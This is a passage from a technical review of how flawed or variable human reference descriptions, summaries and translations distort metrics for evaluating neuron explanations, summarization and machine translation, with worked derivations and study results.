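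They also used the dataset to grade MILAN, computing the BERTScore between its descriptions and the human ones for units left out of training. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks. Network Dissection, an older method that picks one label from a fixed list, scored 0.21 to 0.25. Different workers' descriptions of the same unit scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other, so on all four networks MILAN's descriptions were closer to the workers' than the workers' were to one another.

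Part of this gap may come from how the score uses the three human descriptions, and part probably comes from MILAN's plainer language. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and drew on a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, while the workers' descriptions averaged 4.5 words and drew on 4,600. Hernandez and colleagues presented the scores mainly as a sanity check and warned that the human descriptions may be noisy.

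### "Depictions"

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) presented Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), a method that needs no human descriptions. A captioning model describes the images that most activate a unit, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate phrases summarizing what the captions share. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each phrase. DnD chooses among the phrases by how strongly their pictures activate the unit and how closely those pictures resemble the original images.

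Bai and colleagues compared DnD with MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 103 units from four intermediate layers of ResNet-152, one of the networks in MILANNOTATIONS. They picked the units at random from those on which the workers had agreed fairly well, meaning that two of the three human descriptions had a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.81. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) chooses each description from a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English.

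Bai and colleagues measured similarity to the human descriptions using CLIP's text embeddings, embeddings from the sentence-embedding model mpnet, and BERTScore. As a constant baseline, they also gave every unit the description "depictions". The last column of the table shows how similar the human descriptions of the same unit were to each other.

| Measure | Layers | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | DnD | "Depictions" | Between workers |
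|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All four | 0.7698 | 0.7390 | 0.7766 | **0.7864** | 0.7884 |
| CLIP | Layer 4 only | 0.7739 | 0.7291 | **0.7825** | 0.7820 | 0.7845 |
| mpnet | All four | 0.1391 | 0.1970 | 0.1089 | **0.2496** | 0.1215 |
| mpnet | Layer 4 only | 0.1973 | 0.1995 | 0.1132 | **0.2501** | 0.1252 |
| BERTScore | All four | 0.8472 | 0.8368 | 0.8489 | **0.8541** | 0.8482 |
| BERTScore | Layer 4 only | 0.8456 | 0.8374 | **0.8539** | 0.8475 | 0.8501 |

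Bold marks the best of the four automatic answers. "Depictions" had a higher average score than all three methods on every measure, and it also scored higher than them in each of layers 1 to 3. DnD scored higher only in layer 4, on CLIP and BERTScore, and its CLIP lead was tiny.

Measured with mpnet, the word "depictions" was twice as close to the workers' descriptions as those descriptions were to each other. Measured with CLIP, the workers' descriptions were slightly closer to each other than to "depictions", but Bai and colleagues had used CLIP to select units with similar human descriptions, which raises the workers' CLIP score.

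### Why a constant answer can win

This result can happen even when the human descriptions are informative. If we represent each description by a vector of length 1, the cosine similarity of two descriptions is the dot product of their vectors. Let a be the average similarity between two human descriptions of the same unit, and b the average similarity between human descriptions of different units.

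Now let m be the average of all the human description vectors. A constant answer with vector c has an average score of c · m. This is highest when c points in the same direction as m, and it then equals the length of m. The square of that length is m · m, the average dot product over all pairs of human descriptions. With many units, nearly all of these pairs come from different units, so the square is about b. Therefore

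best constant score ≈ √b

Another worker describing the same unit has an average score of a. The constant answer scores higher whenever √b is greater than a. Since b is less than 1, √b is greater than b, so the constant answer still scores higher when a is between b and √b.

As with the tennis photograph earlier, the generic answer wins because it leaves out each worker's choices of wording and detail. The tennis caption at least described a particular photograph, but here the same answer is used for every unit.

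The same argument, applied to one unit at a time, gives the score of an ideal description that contains everything the workers agree on about that unit. It comes to at most about √a. For example, if a is 0.40 and b is 0.25:

| Answer | Average similarity to a human description |
|---|---|
| A worker's description of a different unit | 0.25 |
| Another worker's description of the same unit | 0.40 |
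| The best constant answer | 0.50 |
| An ideal description of the unit | up to 0.63 |

The human descriptions in this example are informative, because descriptions of the same unit match each other much better than descriptions of different units. Giving the same answer for every unit still scores better than a typical worker, though not better than an ideal description.

### What the test proves

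Similarity to MILANNOTATIONS, averaged over units, is not a sound way to rank these methods. It ranks a useless answer first, which leaves little reason to trust its order for the others. That order also depends on which of the three similarity measures is used. DnD is the best of the three methods by CLIP and BERTScore but the worst by mpnet.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the dataset is unreliable as ground truth for comparing methods, and they suggest that noise and disagreement between workers are the cause. The derivation shows that the constant could also win if every worker had been careful and correct, so we can infer little about the quality of the work from its win, and we can't conclude that the descriptions are uninformative.

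The published figures don't settle that. The word "depictions" scored 0.2496 with mpnet, and the best constant must score at least as high, so b is at least about 0.06. Two workers' descriptions of the same unit had a similarity of 0.1215. Workers therefore agree about twice as much on the same unit as on different ones if b is close to 0.06, but if it is close to 0.12, their descriptions contain nothing about the unit that mpnet can detect.

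A shuffled-pairs control would settle the question by matching each human description with a human description of a different, randomly chosen unit and computing the average similarity, which is b. One could also run this control on each method by scoring its descriptions against the wrong units. I would especially like to see this for CLIP-Dissect, whose mpnet score stays between 0.185 and 0.204 in all four layers. Single words may get about 0.2 from mpnet whatever unit they describe.

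An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues provides separate evidence that the human descriptions are informative. They trained a network on images of ten classes, and half of the training images had the correct class name printed in a corner. They tested it on images with a randomly chosen class name in the corner, which lowered its accuracy to 58.8 percent. MILAN, which had learned to describe units from the human descriptions, labeled 300 of the network's units as responding to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 points. When the researchers chose which units to delete from all units instead of only those with text labels, the gain was less than one point. Descriptions no better than "depictions" could not have identified the units to delete.

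### Units without one correct description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) object to any comparison with a "correct" description, because many units probably don't have one. Some units respond to several unrelated things. Hernandez and colleagues found one that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, and MILAN's description of it missed the cupcakes. Other units respond to a visual pattern that has no common name. Three people can describe such a unit differently without any of them making a mistake, so hiring better workers would not remove the disagreement.

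A description can also be too narrow even when all the workers agree on it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that people see only the images that activate a unit most, which may not be typical of what it does. If those images all show dogs, everyone may write "dogs" for a unit that also responds to cats, though somewhat less strongly.

The alternatives below avoid comparing a description with a human-written one, except for the first, which uses units whose correct description is known.

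### Class names and human ratings

Each unit in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, so the class name can serve as the reference. Bai and colleagues used the 1,000 output units of ResNet-50 to compare DnD with MILAN. DnD's descriptions were closer to the class names on all three measures, with the largest gap on mpnet (0.46 against 0.28). A class name is much less ambiguous than a worker's summary of 15 images, but only units that developers trained to match a name have one. A method could do well on these units and badly on those in earlier layers, which are the ones researchers need described.

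Bai and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate descriptions of those units. Workers saw the ten images that activated a unit most and four descriptions, each from a different method. They rated how accurately each description matched most of the images on a scale from 1 to 5, then picked the best description. The table shows the results for 800 units of ResNet-50.

| Method | Average rating | Chosen as best (%) |
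|---|---|---|
| DnD | 4.15 | 51 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13 |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13 |

These differences are far larger than those in the comparison with MILANNOTATIONS. However, Bai and colleagues discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of the best description contradicted the ratings. They selected the images by average activation over the whole picture, and note that maximum activation would probably have been better for MILAN.

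A bigger problem is that the workers saw only images that activated the unit. "Depictions" accurately describes any ten images, so a worker who took the question literally would have to give it a 5. Workers might mark it down for being vague, but they would not see that it also fits thousands of images that don't activate the unit.

### Turning the description into pictures

Kopf and colleagues test a description by generating images from it. Their procedure, CoSy, has three steps:

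1. An image generator draws a set of pictures using the description as its prompt.
2. The network processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and a program records the unit's activation for each.
3. The program measures how much higher the activations are for the generated pictures.

One of its two scores, the AUC, compares every generated picture with every control picture and is the share of these pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation. A perfect AUC is 1, and chance would give 0.5. The other score is the average activation of the generated pictures minus that of the control pictures, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the generated pictures have activations of 4 and 2.5 and the control pictures have 1, 2 and 3, the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.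 The averages are 3.25 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the second score is 1.25.

Kopf and colleagues first checked CoSy on output units of four networks. The correct class names got an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen class names. "Depictions" would probably also score near 0.5 for most units, because the word doesn't name anything specific for the generator to draw.

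They then tested three methods on units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged an AUC of 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which selects labels by AUC, averaged 0.73 to 0.96, and MILAN averaged 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT's results need some caution because it optimizes the same score and shares authors with CoSy, but neither fact can explain CLIP-Dissect's lead over MILAN.

Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the image generator. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to turn into a picture even when they are right. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a description should be understandable enough to draw.

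Researchers still use this kind of test. *LINE* (2026) reports CoSy's AUC for a newer description method. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies a similar idea to neurons in monkey visual cortex. It uses vision-language models to propose what a neuron responds to, then checks the proposals with digital twins, which are models that predict the neuron's response.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

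A generated picture can show that a description fits part of what a unit responds to, but not whether it leaves something out. Oikarinen and colleagues explain this with an imaginary unit that is active only for pets. Six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table scores four descriptions in three ways:

- Recall is the share of the images activating the unit that the description fits.
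- Precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the unit.
- IoU is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Depictions" would get the same scores as "animal", since both fit all six images. Ratings of the most activating images in effect measure only recall, which cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". CoSy has the opposite weakness and cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet", because pictures of dogs would activate this unit just as well as pictures of pets in general.

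Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for any measure. Both start with the list of images that a correct description fits. The missing-labels test removes about half of these images at random, and the extra-labels test adds about as many wrong images as there were right ones. The score should fall in both tests. Only five of 18 measures passed both: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and AUPRC, a measure designed for rare categories. Cosine similarity here compares a unit's activations with the list of fitting images and doesn't involve text embeddings.

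Most of the others failed because the things that activate a unit tend to be rare. Suppose a unit is active for 10 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 and 10 more. The unit is inactive for half of the images the description fits, and the IoU is 0.50. But the description is still correct for 9,990 images, so its plain accuracy is 99.9 percent.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a measure is good, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units with known concepts. They checked how consistently each measure scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by the type of AUC that CoSy uses at 0.76 and recall at 0.67. Most of the units were output units, and the order may be different in earlier layers.

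All these measures concern what activates a unit. They don't cover what the network does with the activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider equally important. Deleting the text units tested part of what the network does with their activations.

### Asking people about images instead of units

To compute the correlation, someone has to judge whether the description fits each image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that this would cost about $600 for one description of one unit, with three crowd workers per image. They lowered the cost in two ways.

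One was to choose the images more carefully. Most images neither activate the unit nor fit the description, so a small random sample may contain no useful ones. The researchers showed workers mainly images where the unit was strongly active and an image-text model that takes little compute predicted that the description would fit. They then weighted each answer to correct for how likely its image was to be chosen. This reduced the number of answers needed for the same precision by a factor of about 30.

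The other was to allow for mistakes. Workers gave the wrong answer 13 percent of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". For a concept that appears in one image out of 100, false alarms would greatly outnumber correct answers. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with the initial probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1 percent and two of three workers say yes, the odds are

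(0.01/0.99) × (0.87/0.13)² × (0.13/0.87) ≈ 0.068

which is a probability of 6 percent. A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. If all three say yes, the probability is 75 percent. This reduced the number of answers needed by another factor of about five, and the two changes together cut the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

People still make the judgments, but they answer a simple question about one image at a time instead of guessing what a unit does. The results differ from the earlier ratings. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit by a weighted list such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", did best overall. It outperformed DnD, the clear winner when workers saw only the most activating images. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed Linear Explanations, also co-wrote DnD, so favoritism is an unlikely reason for the change.

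## The same problem in reference summaries and translations

Studies of image and neuron descriptions seldom vary the quality of the references while keeping everything else the same, but studies of text summarization and machine translation have done so several times. They use many of the same metrics as caption research, including BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and BERTScore. Journalists or professional translators wrote many of their references, so the results also help show whether more skilled, better-paid writers solve the problem.

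### News summaries

The two most popular tests of news summarization use references written for other purposes. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights that the two sites print alongside their articles. XSum uses the bold opening of a BBC article and usually removes it from the text to be summarized. Like alt-text, these references may work well on the original page but badly on their own. For example, a CNN/DailyMail reference about a £140,000 handbag doesn't name the brand until its last sentence.

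For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) took 100 articles from each collection. Mechanical Turk workers rated the references along with summaries by ten language models and two older models trained on these collections. They rated faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports the summary, as yes or no, and scored coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

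The researchers then ranked the models by each of five metrics and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the raters' ranking. Tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Instruct Davinci, in the table, is an early version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

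| Collection | Quality | References' rating | Instruct Davinci's rating | Tau, ROUGE-L | Tau, all five metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Faithfulness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Coherence | 3.20 | 4.15 | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.62 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Relevance | 3.94 | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| XSum | Faithfulness | 0.37 | 0.97 | −0.27 | −0.27 to −0.08 |
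| XSum | Coherence | 4.13 | 4.41 | 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| XSum | Relevance | 3.00 | 4.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.41 |

The metrics tracked human judgment best on qualities that the references had. XSum's references are coherent, and the metrics ranked models fairly well for coherence. But raters found only 37 percent of the references faithful, and on faithfulness all five metrics correlated slightly negatively with human judgment.

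The negative correlation probably arises because models imitate the references. A model that learns to add unsupported facts, as the references do, writes summaries that resemble them more and so score higher. The two older models had been trained on XSum's references, and only 57 to 58 percent of their summaries were faithful. When Zhang and colleagues put five references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, its faithfulness fell from 0.97 to 0.77.

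Six rows from two collections are not much evidence, so Zhang and colleagues also replaced the references. They hired six freelance writers, chosen after a trial of five articles each, and asked them to write as if updating the readers of a newsletter. Each summary took 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4. Raters gave these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness. When the researchers used them as references, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness on XSum went from negative to clearly positive. The models and the metric were the same, so this is good evidence that bad references had caused much of the failure, although the researchers tested only one metric and one quality.

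Even with the new references, annotators in a blind comparison of 100 pairs preferred the freelancers' summaries and Instruct Davinci's about equally often. They agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. One annotator had written some of the human summaries and rarely copied phrases from the article, but preferred the model's summaries, which copied more, 57 percent of the time.

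### Different references, different rankings

Good human summaries of the same document also differ a great deal. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this affects model rankings. One of their datasets, SummEval, has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with the original highlights and ten summaries by crowd workers. They drew one reference per article at random, ranked 20 systems by a metric, and repeated this 100 times. The last column below gives the share of system pairs in a different order, calculated as (1 − tau)/2.

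| Metric | Average tau between two rankings | Pairs of systems in a different order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 31 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 19 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 12 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 11 |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | 0.86 | 7 |

A researcher who compares two systems by BLEU with one reference per article could therefore get the opposite result almost a third of the time by using different references. ROUGE needs five to ten references per article to be as stable as BERTScore is with one. Yet ROUGE appeared in 79 percent of the recent summarization papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed, and most summarization datasets have only one reference per article.

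They also had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, five by people and four by language models for each document. They report that the models typically scored higher than people, but the margins were small:

| Source | Coherence | Consistency with the document | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 |
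| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.48 | 4.70 | 4.22 |

The models scored higher in nine of the 16 comparisons with people and lower in six. Averaged over the four qualities, only Claude did better than the human writers. On these documents, the metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings of individual summaries, and adding references didn't help.

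Casola and colleagues also scored the original CNN/DailyMail highlights against the ten crowd-written summaries. The highlights scored worse than nearly every model on word-overlap metrics. Part of the gap comes from wording, since they scored above almost all the older systems on BLEURT. But the result suggests that professionally written summaries don't make good references if they were written for another purpose.

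### Paraphrased translations

Unlike the journalists, translators write their references for the task. Most of the evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups submit translations of the same texts and organizers have people rate them.

Professional translators often keep the word order and phrasing of the source text, which produces a style known as translationese. Metrics that count matching words therefore give higher scores to machine translations that do the same than to equally good ones that sound more natural. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tried to remove this advantage by having linguists rewrite references. A simple request to paraphrase produced only minor edits, so they asked the linguists to change as much as possible while keeping the meaning.

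One English headline reads "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The usual German translation follows it phrase by phrase. One German paraphrase puts the churches' problems first, roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin's" in English.

Freitag and colleagues studied this problem using 1,997 sentences from WMT 2019. They bought a second professional translation, had people rate how well each reference conveyed the source, and ranked the 22 translation systems by their BLEU scores against each reference.

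| Reference | Human rating, 0 to 100 | Tau between BLEU and human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Best-rated of these four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

Scoring against the paraphrase of the original reference reduced wrongly ordered pairs of systems from about 32 to about 24 out of 231, although raters liked the paraphrase less than the original. Picking the best-rated version of every sentence raised the human rating by ten points but ordered the systems no better than the paraphrase did.

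The paraphrases made more difference for three systems built to differ in how natural their translations sound. Raters scored these systems 84.5, 86.1 and 87.8. With the original references, BLEU gave them 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, which puts the worst system first. With the paraphrases, BLEU gave them 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, the same order as the raters, though such small gaps could easily be due to chance. The phrases that matched are more convincing evidence for the paraphrases. For the winning WMT system, the most frequent four-token match with the original references was the German for ", he said." With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were phrases such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which carry some of the sentence's content.

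The ratings probably undervalued the paraphrases. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) included a paraphrased reference among ten English–German translations from WMT 2020. It ranked last in the official WMT ratings, but professional translators ranked it third, behind two ordinary human translations and ahead of all seven systems. The 2020 result is therefore good evidence that style matters, but weak evidence that a less accurate reference can work better.

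### Four translators, one text

Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, tested quality more directly. They used four Czech translations of the same English news. R1 and R2 came from standard agencies and R3 from a high-quality agency. Translation scholars wrote R4, using a procedure designed to produce the best possible translation. For each translation, they measured how well six metrics correlated with human ratings of individual sentences. Correlations for individual sentences are much lower than those for whole systems. The costs below are the relative prices they assumed.

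| Reference | Cost | BLEU | COMET (2020) | Average of six metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 0.082 | 0.172 | 0.129 |
| R2 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.176 | 0.141 |
| R3 | 2 | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| R4 | 3 | 0.103 | 0.181 | 0.147 |

The worst translation gave the worst results, and the most refined one came second. A version of COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, uses only the source and the machine translation. It scored 0.171, so giving COMET the R1 reference as well barely helped. However, R1 seems to consist largely of corrected output from one of the competing systems, which could favor that system and hurt the results for reasons that have little to do with R1's general quality.

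Zouhar and Bojar blame R4's second place on its restructured sentences. The scholars wanted natural Czech word order, so their translations had fewer matches with the more literal machine translations. For one system's translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best", BLEU scores ranged from 10 to 100 across thirteen good references. The score was lowest against the best human translation, which moved the students to the end of the sentence.

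Restructuring helped in the 2020 paraphrase study and seems to have hurt here. The results probably differ because Freitag and colleagues ranked whole systems, while Zouhar and Bojar looked at individual sentences. An unusual sentence structure makes each sentence's score less predictable, but much of that averages out over 2,000 sentences. A preference for literal translations remains after averaging because it shifts every sentence's score in the same direction.

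Editing a cheap reference worked about as well as buying a good one. After professional translators corrected R1, the average correlation rose from 0.129 to 0.154, the same as for R3. The same editing raised the correlation by only 0.004 for R3 and 0.002 for R4. Averaging the scores from all four original references gave 0.166, higher than any single reference, and adding more than about seven references brought little further gain. The experiment covers one language pair and a small set of sentences, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

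### Where human translations rank now

The case for keeping human translations as the standard depends partly on who compares them with machine translations. In the Chinese–English part of WMT 2020, crowd workers rated one human translation alongside eight machine systems and ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in the same material, counting five points for a major error and one for most minor ones. The professionals found a clear difference that the crowd workers had missed. The two human translations averaged 3.4 and 3.6 error points per segment (usually a sentence), while the best system averaged 5.0.

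The metrics also ranked human translations poorly. For English–German, their average tau with the professionals' ranking was 0.64 for machine translations alone, but 0.12 when human translations were included. CIDEr similarly failed to rank human captions above worse ones by models.

In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) followed the human references through the next WMT campaigns, which applied professional-style error marking to the references as well as the systems' translations. Campaigns with two ranks had two references.

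| Year | Languages | Rank of the reference | Segments with at least one error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3 and 35.6 |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5 |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1 of 13 | 58.9 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30.2 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 86.7 |
| 2024 | English–German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9 and 47.6 |
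| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8 |

A human reference ranked first for five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and for none of the three in 2024. In 2024, the best system beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment, which is less than half a minor error. Three language pairs is also a small sample, but the result was the same in all three, and translation models have improved since.

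The share of segments with errors, which runs from 18.6 to 86.7 percent, is a weaker guide to whether a reference is good enough. The cleanest reference, for English–Spanish, ranked eighth, while one with errors in 86 percent of its segments ranked first. Kim and colleagues note that the share also depends on how strictly annotators mark errors, since the two language pairs with the highest shares also had the most errors marked in the machine translations. Many of the errors are trivial. Typos and similar slips were the most common kind that Kim and colleagues tracked, and only about 1 percent of those were major. Content that the source doesn't support was rarer, at about 22 cases per thousand segments, but half of those were major.

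### Planting errors in references

Kim and colleagues then tested how metrics respond to bad references. They took 705 segments translated from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, with references that people had already corrected. They added one of seven kinds of error to each reference and scored the same machine translation against the original and altered versions. Three of the eight metrics use no reference, so their scores don't change. The table covers three of the other five and shows how often their scores rose with the altered reference, and how far MetricX-24's score fell on average, on a 25-point scale.

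| Planted error | chrF rose (%) | xCOMET rose (%) | MetricX-24 rose (%) | MetricX-24, average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Fragments left in English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Whole segment in a third language | 0 | 12 | 14 | 0.8 |
| Neighboring segment instead | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Neighboring segment added | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1.2 |
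| Names swapped | 98 | 27 | 23 | 1.2 |

Kim and colleagues count a metric as robust if the score falls when the reference is flawed. This is an odd standard because the translation hasn't changed, so its score shouldn't either. ChrF, which counts matching runs of characters, falls by 40 points when the reference is in a third language, but only because fewer characters match. When typos affect 30 percent of the reference, even a good translation loses six points on MetricX-24, a quarter of the scale. The small fall when the reference is in a third language, which Kim and colleagues treat as a weakness, may be closer to the right behavior.

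The result they stress most, that no metric detects swapped names, is also the hardest to accept. ChrF scores rose by 43 points on average, but replacing a name in the reference with one that isn't in the translation can only remove matches, so something else must have changed. In the German example they print, the swapped version also rewords the rest of the sentence. The rise was smaller in segments with more names (33 points against 49), as one would expect if the new names lower the score and the rewording raises it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how metrics respond to a wrong name alone.

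For five of the seven error types, adding errors to the references changed which system ranked higher in at most two of 36 pairs. This is reassuring about errors that affect all systems alike, but not about mistakes that some systems share with the references.

Kim and colleagues also looked at naturally occurring errors in references. WMT 2024 had two English–German references, so they scored one against the other, using only the 288 segments where the scored translation had no marked errors. Its average chrF was 59.9 when the reference had no marked errors and 52.2 when it did, and its xCOMET score also fell, from 0.961 to 0.910. But a related metric that doesn't use the reference fell even more, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments where translators made mistakes were probably harder to translate, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the flawed references alone.

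### References written by machines

If systems translate better than people, their output could serve as the reference. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had to take this approach because ten language pairs at WMT 2026 had no human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and metrics that use no reference picked the best version of each. About 145 of the chosen translations were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The metrics had ranked them above correct translations. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed all these cases.

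Human raters later judged the finished references to be as good as the strongest competing systems' translations where the procedure had chosen a translation by a leading model, and up to 17 points out of 100 worse where it had not. Reference-based metrics are still worth using, since Kanojia and colleagues note that they were among the best at matching human judgments at WMT 2025.

### What carries over to images and neurons

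The effect of wording applies most directly to captions, because captions and translations are scored with the same text metrics. A different set of equally good references could therefore change the ranking of captioning models too.

These error rates do not apply to image captions. A translator has to convey everything in the source, so a reviewer can check the translation against it line by line and mark each addition, omission and mistake. An editor can remove a false claim from a caption, but a photograph has no fixed list of contents, so the editor has to decide which omissions matter, and two careful editors may decide differently. Editing may therefore improve cheap translations more than it improves captions.

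Summaries are a closer match to captions because the writer chooses what to include, although claims in a summary can be checked against the article. The XSum result supports the earlier worry that models score better by guessing when the references are full of guesses. It also suggests that references that rarely mention position would be of little use for ranking models on position.

Translations are the least similar to neuron descriptions. Professional translators did better than crowd workers partly because they could read the source text. Nobody can read a neuron like a text, so better-paid writers would still have to describe it from the same few images.

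## Checking and repairing human references

Benchmark builders can learn a lot about their references before grading any model, even though a photograph has no source text to compare a description with. The easiest check uses only the references.

### Scoring descriptions against each other

If several people have described each item, a program can score each description against the others for that item, as if a model had written it, and then average the scores. Wang and Gaizauskas ran this leave-one-out comparison on eight datasets in *Cross-validating Image Description Datasets and Evaluation Metrics*. They then repeated it, replacing each held-out description with one written for a different, randomly chosen image. This shuffled-pairs control would have helped with the neuron descriptions. The table shows average CIDEr scores before the usual multiplication by ten.

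| Dataset | Description of the same image | Description of another image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageCLEF 2015 (varied web images) | 0.0949 | 0.0029 | 33 |
| VLT2K (people performing actions) | 0.1372 | 0.0095 | 14 |
| Abstract Scenes (clip art) | 0.0384 | 0.0066 | 6 |

A ratio near 1 would mean that, by this metric, the descriptions contain almost nothing specific to their own image. The cause could be the writers or the design of the dataset. Abstract Scenes has the lowest ratio partly because its workers described different aspects of each scene and partly because its makers produced ten similar scenes from every starting sentence. A low ratio is therefore a reason to read some of the descriptions before throwing any out.

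Extra references raise BLEU scores, so this check can't use BLEU to compare datasets with different numbers of references. In a dataset with fifty descriptions per image, at least half of the descriptions got a perfect BLEU score.

Leave-one-out scores measure agreement, so they miss any error that most writers share. For the Flickr30K photograph where several workers wrote about a boss, the one caption that described only what the picture shows would probably score lowest.

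### Auditing a sample

Finding shared errors requires comparing the descriptions with the items. An expert can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of bad descriptions and n is the sample size. If 10 out of 100 descriptions contain a false claim, the estimate is 10 percent, with a standard error of 3 points. If none do, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 100 would contain no errors.

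Auditors should write down the main facts about an item before they read its description. Otherwise they will tend to check the description's claims and overlook what is missing. At least two people should judge each description independently. In Tanti's ratings of COCO captions, the share counted as bad ranged from 1 to 38 percent, depending on how many raters had to object.

The kind of error matters as much as the error rate. Editing can fix isolated mistakes, but when many descriptions contain the same guess, that suggests a problem with the instructions given to the writers.

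### Hiding references among model outputs

A reference can be accurate and still be worse than the outputs it is used to grade. Researchers can test for this by mixing references with model outputs and having people rate them all without knowing which is which.

In *GroundCap*, Oliveira, Teodoro and Martins de Matos (2025) collected human ratings of both reference captions and model captions for film frames. The captions link phrases to objects that a detector found in the frame. Three people rated each caption from 1 to 5, in random order, and nobody rated a caption they had worked on. The references averaged 4.34 for overall quality, and captions from a model trained on the dataset averaged 4.22. The averages for linking phrases to objects correctly were 4.23 for the references and 4.22 for the model.

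As with the DOCCI descriptions, these scores are too close to give much reason to trust the reference over the model. Separate ratings for each quality show where the references still score higher. If they score lower, an audit can help determine whether they contain errors or raters preferred the models' style.

### Adding references

The simplest repair is to collect more descriptions of each item. In a pilot study with 120 sentences for each of 50 photographs, Vedantam and colleagues tested how many are worth having. They measured how often a metric agreed with people about which of two sentences was more similar to the human descriptions. For single-word ROUGE, agreement rose from 63 percent with one reference to 77 percent with five. CIDEr and ROUGE kept improving up to about 50 references and then leveled off. BLEU got worse with more references, which they attribute to a higher chance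 of matching a poor one.

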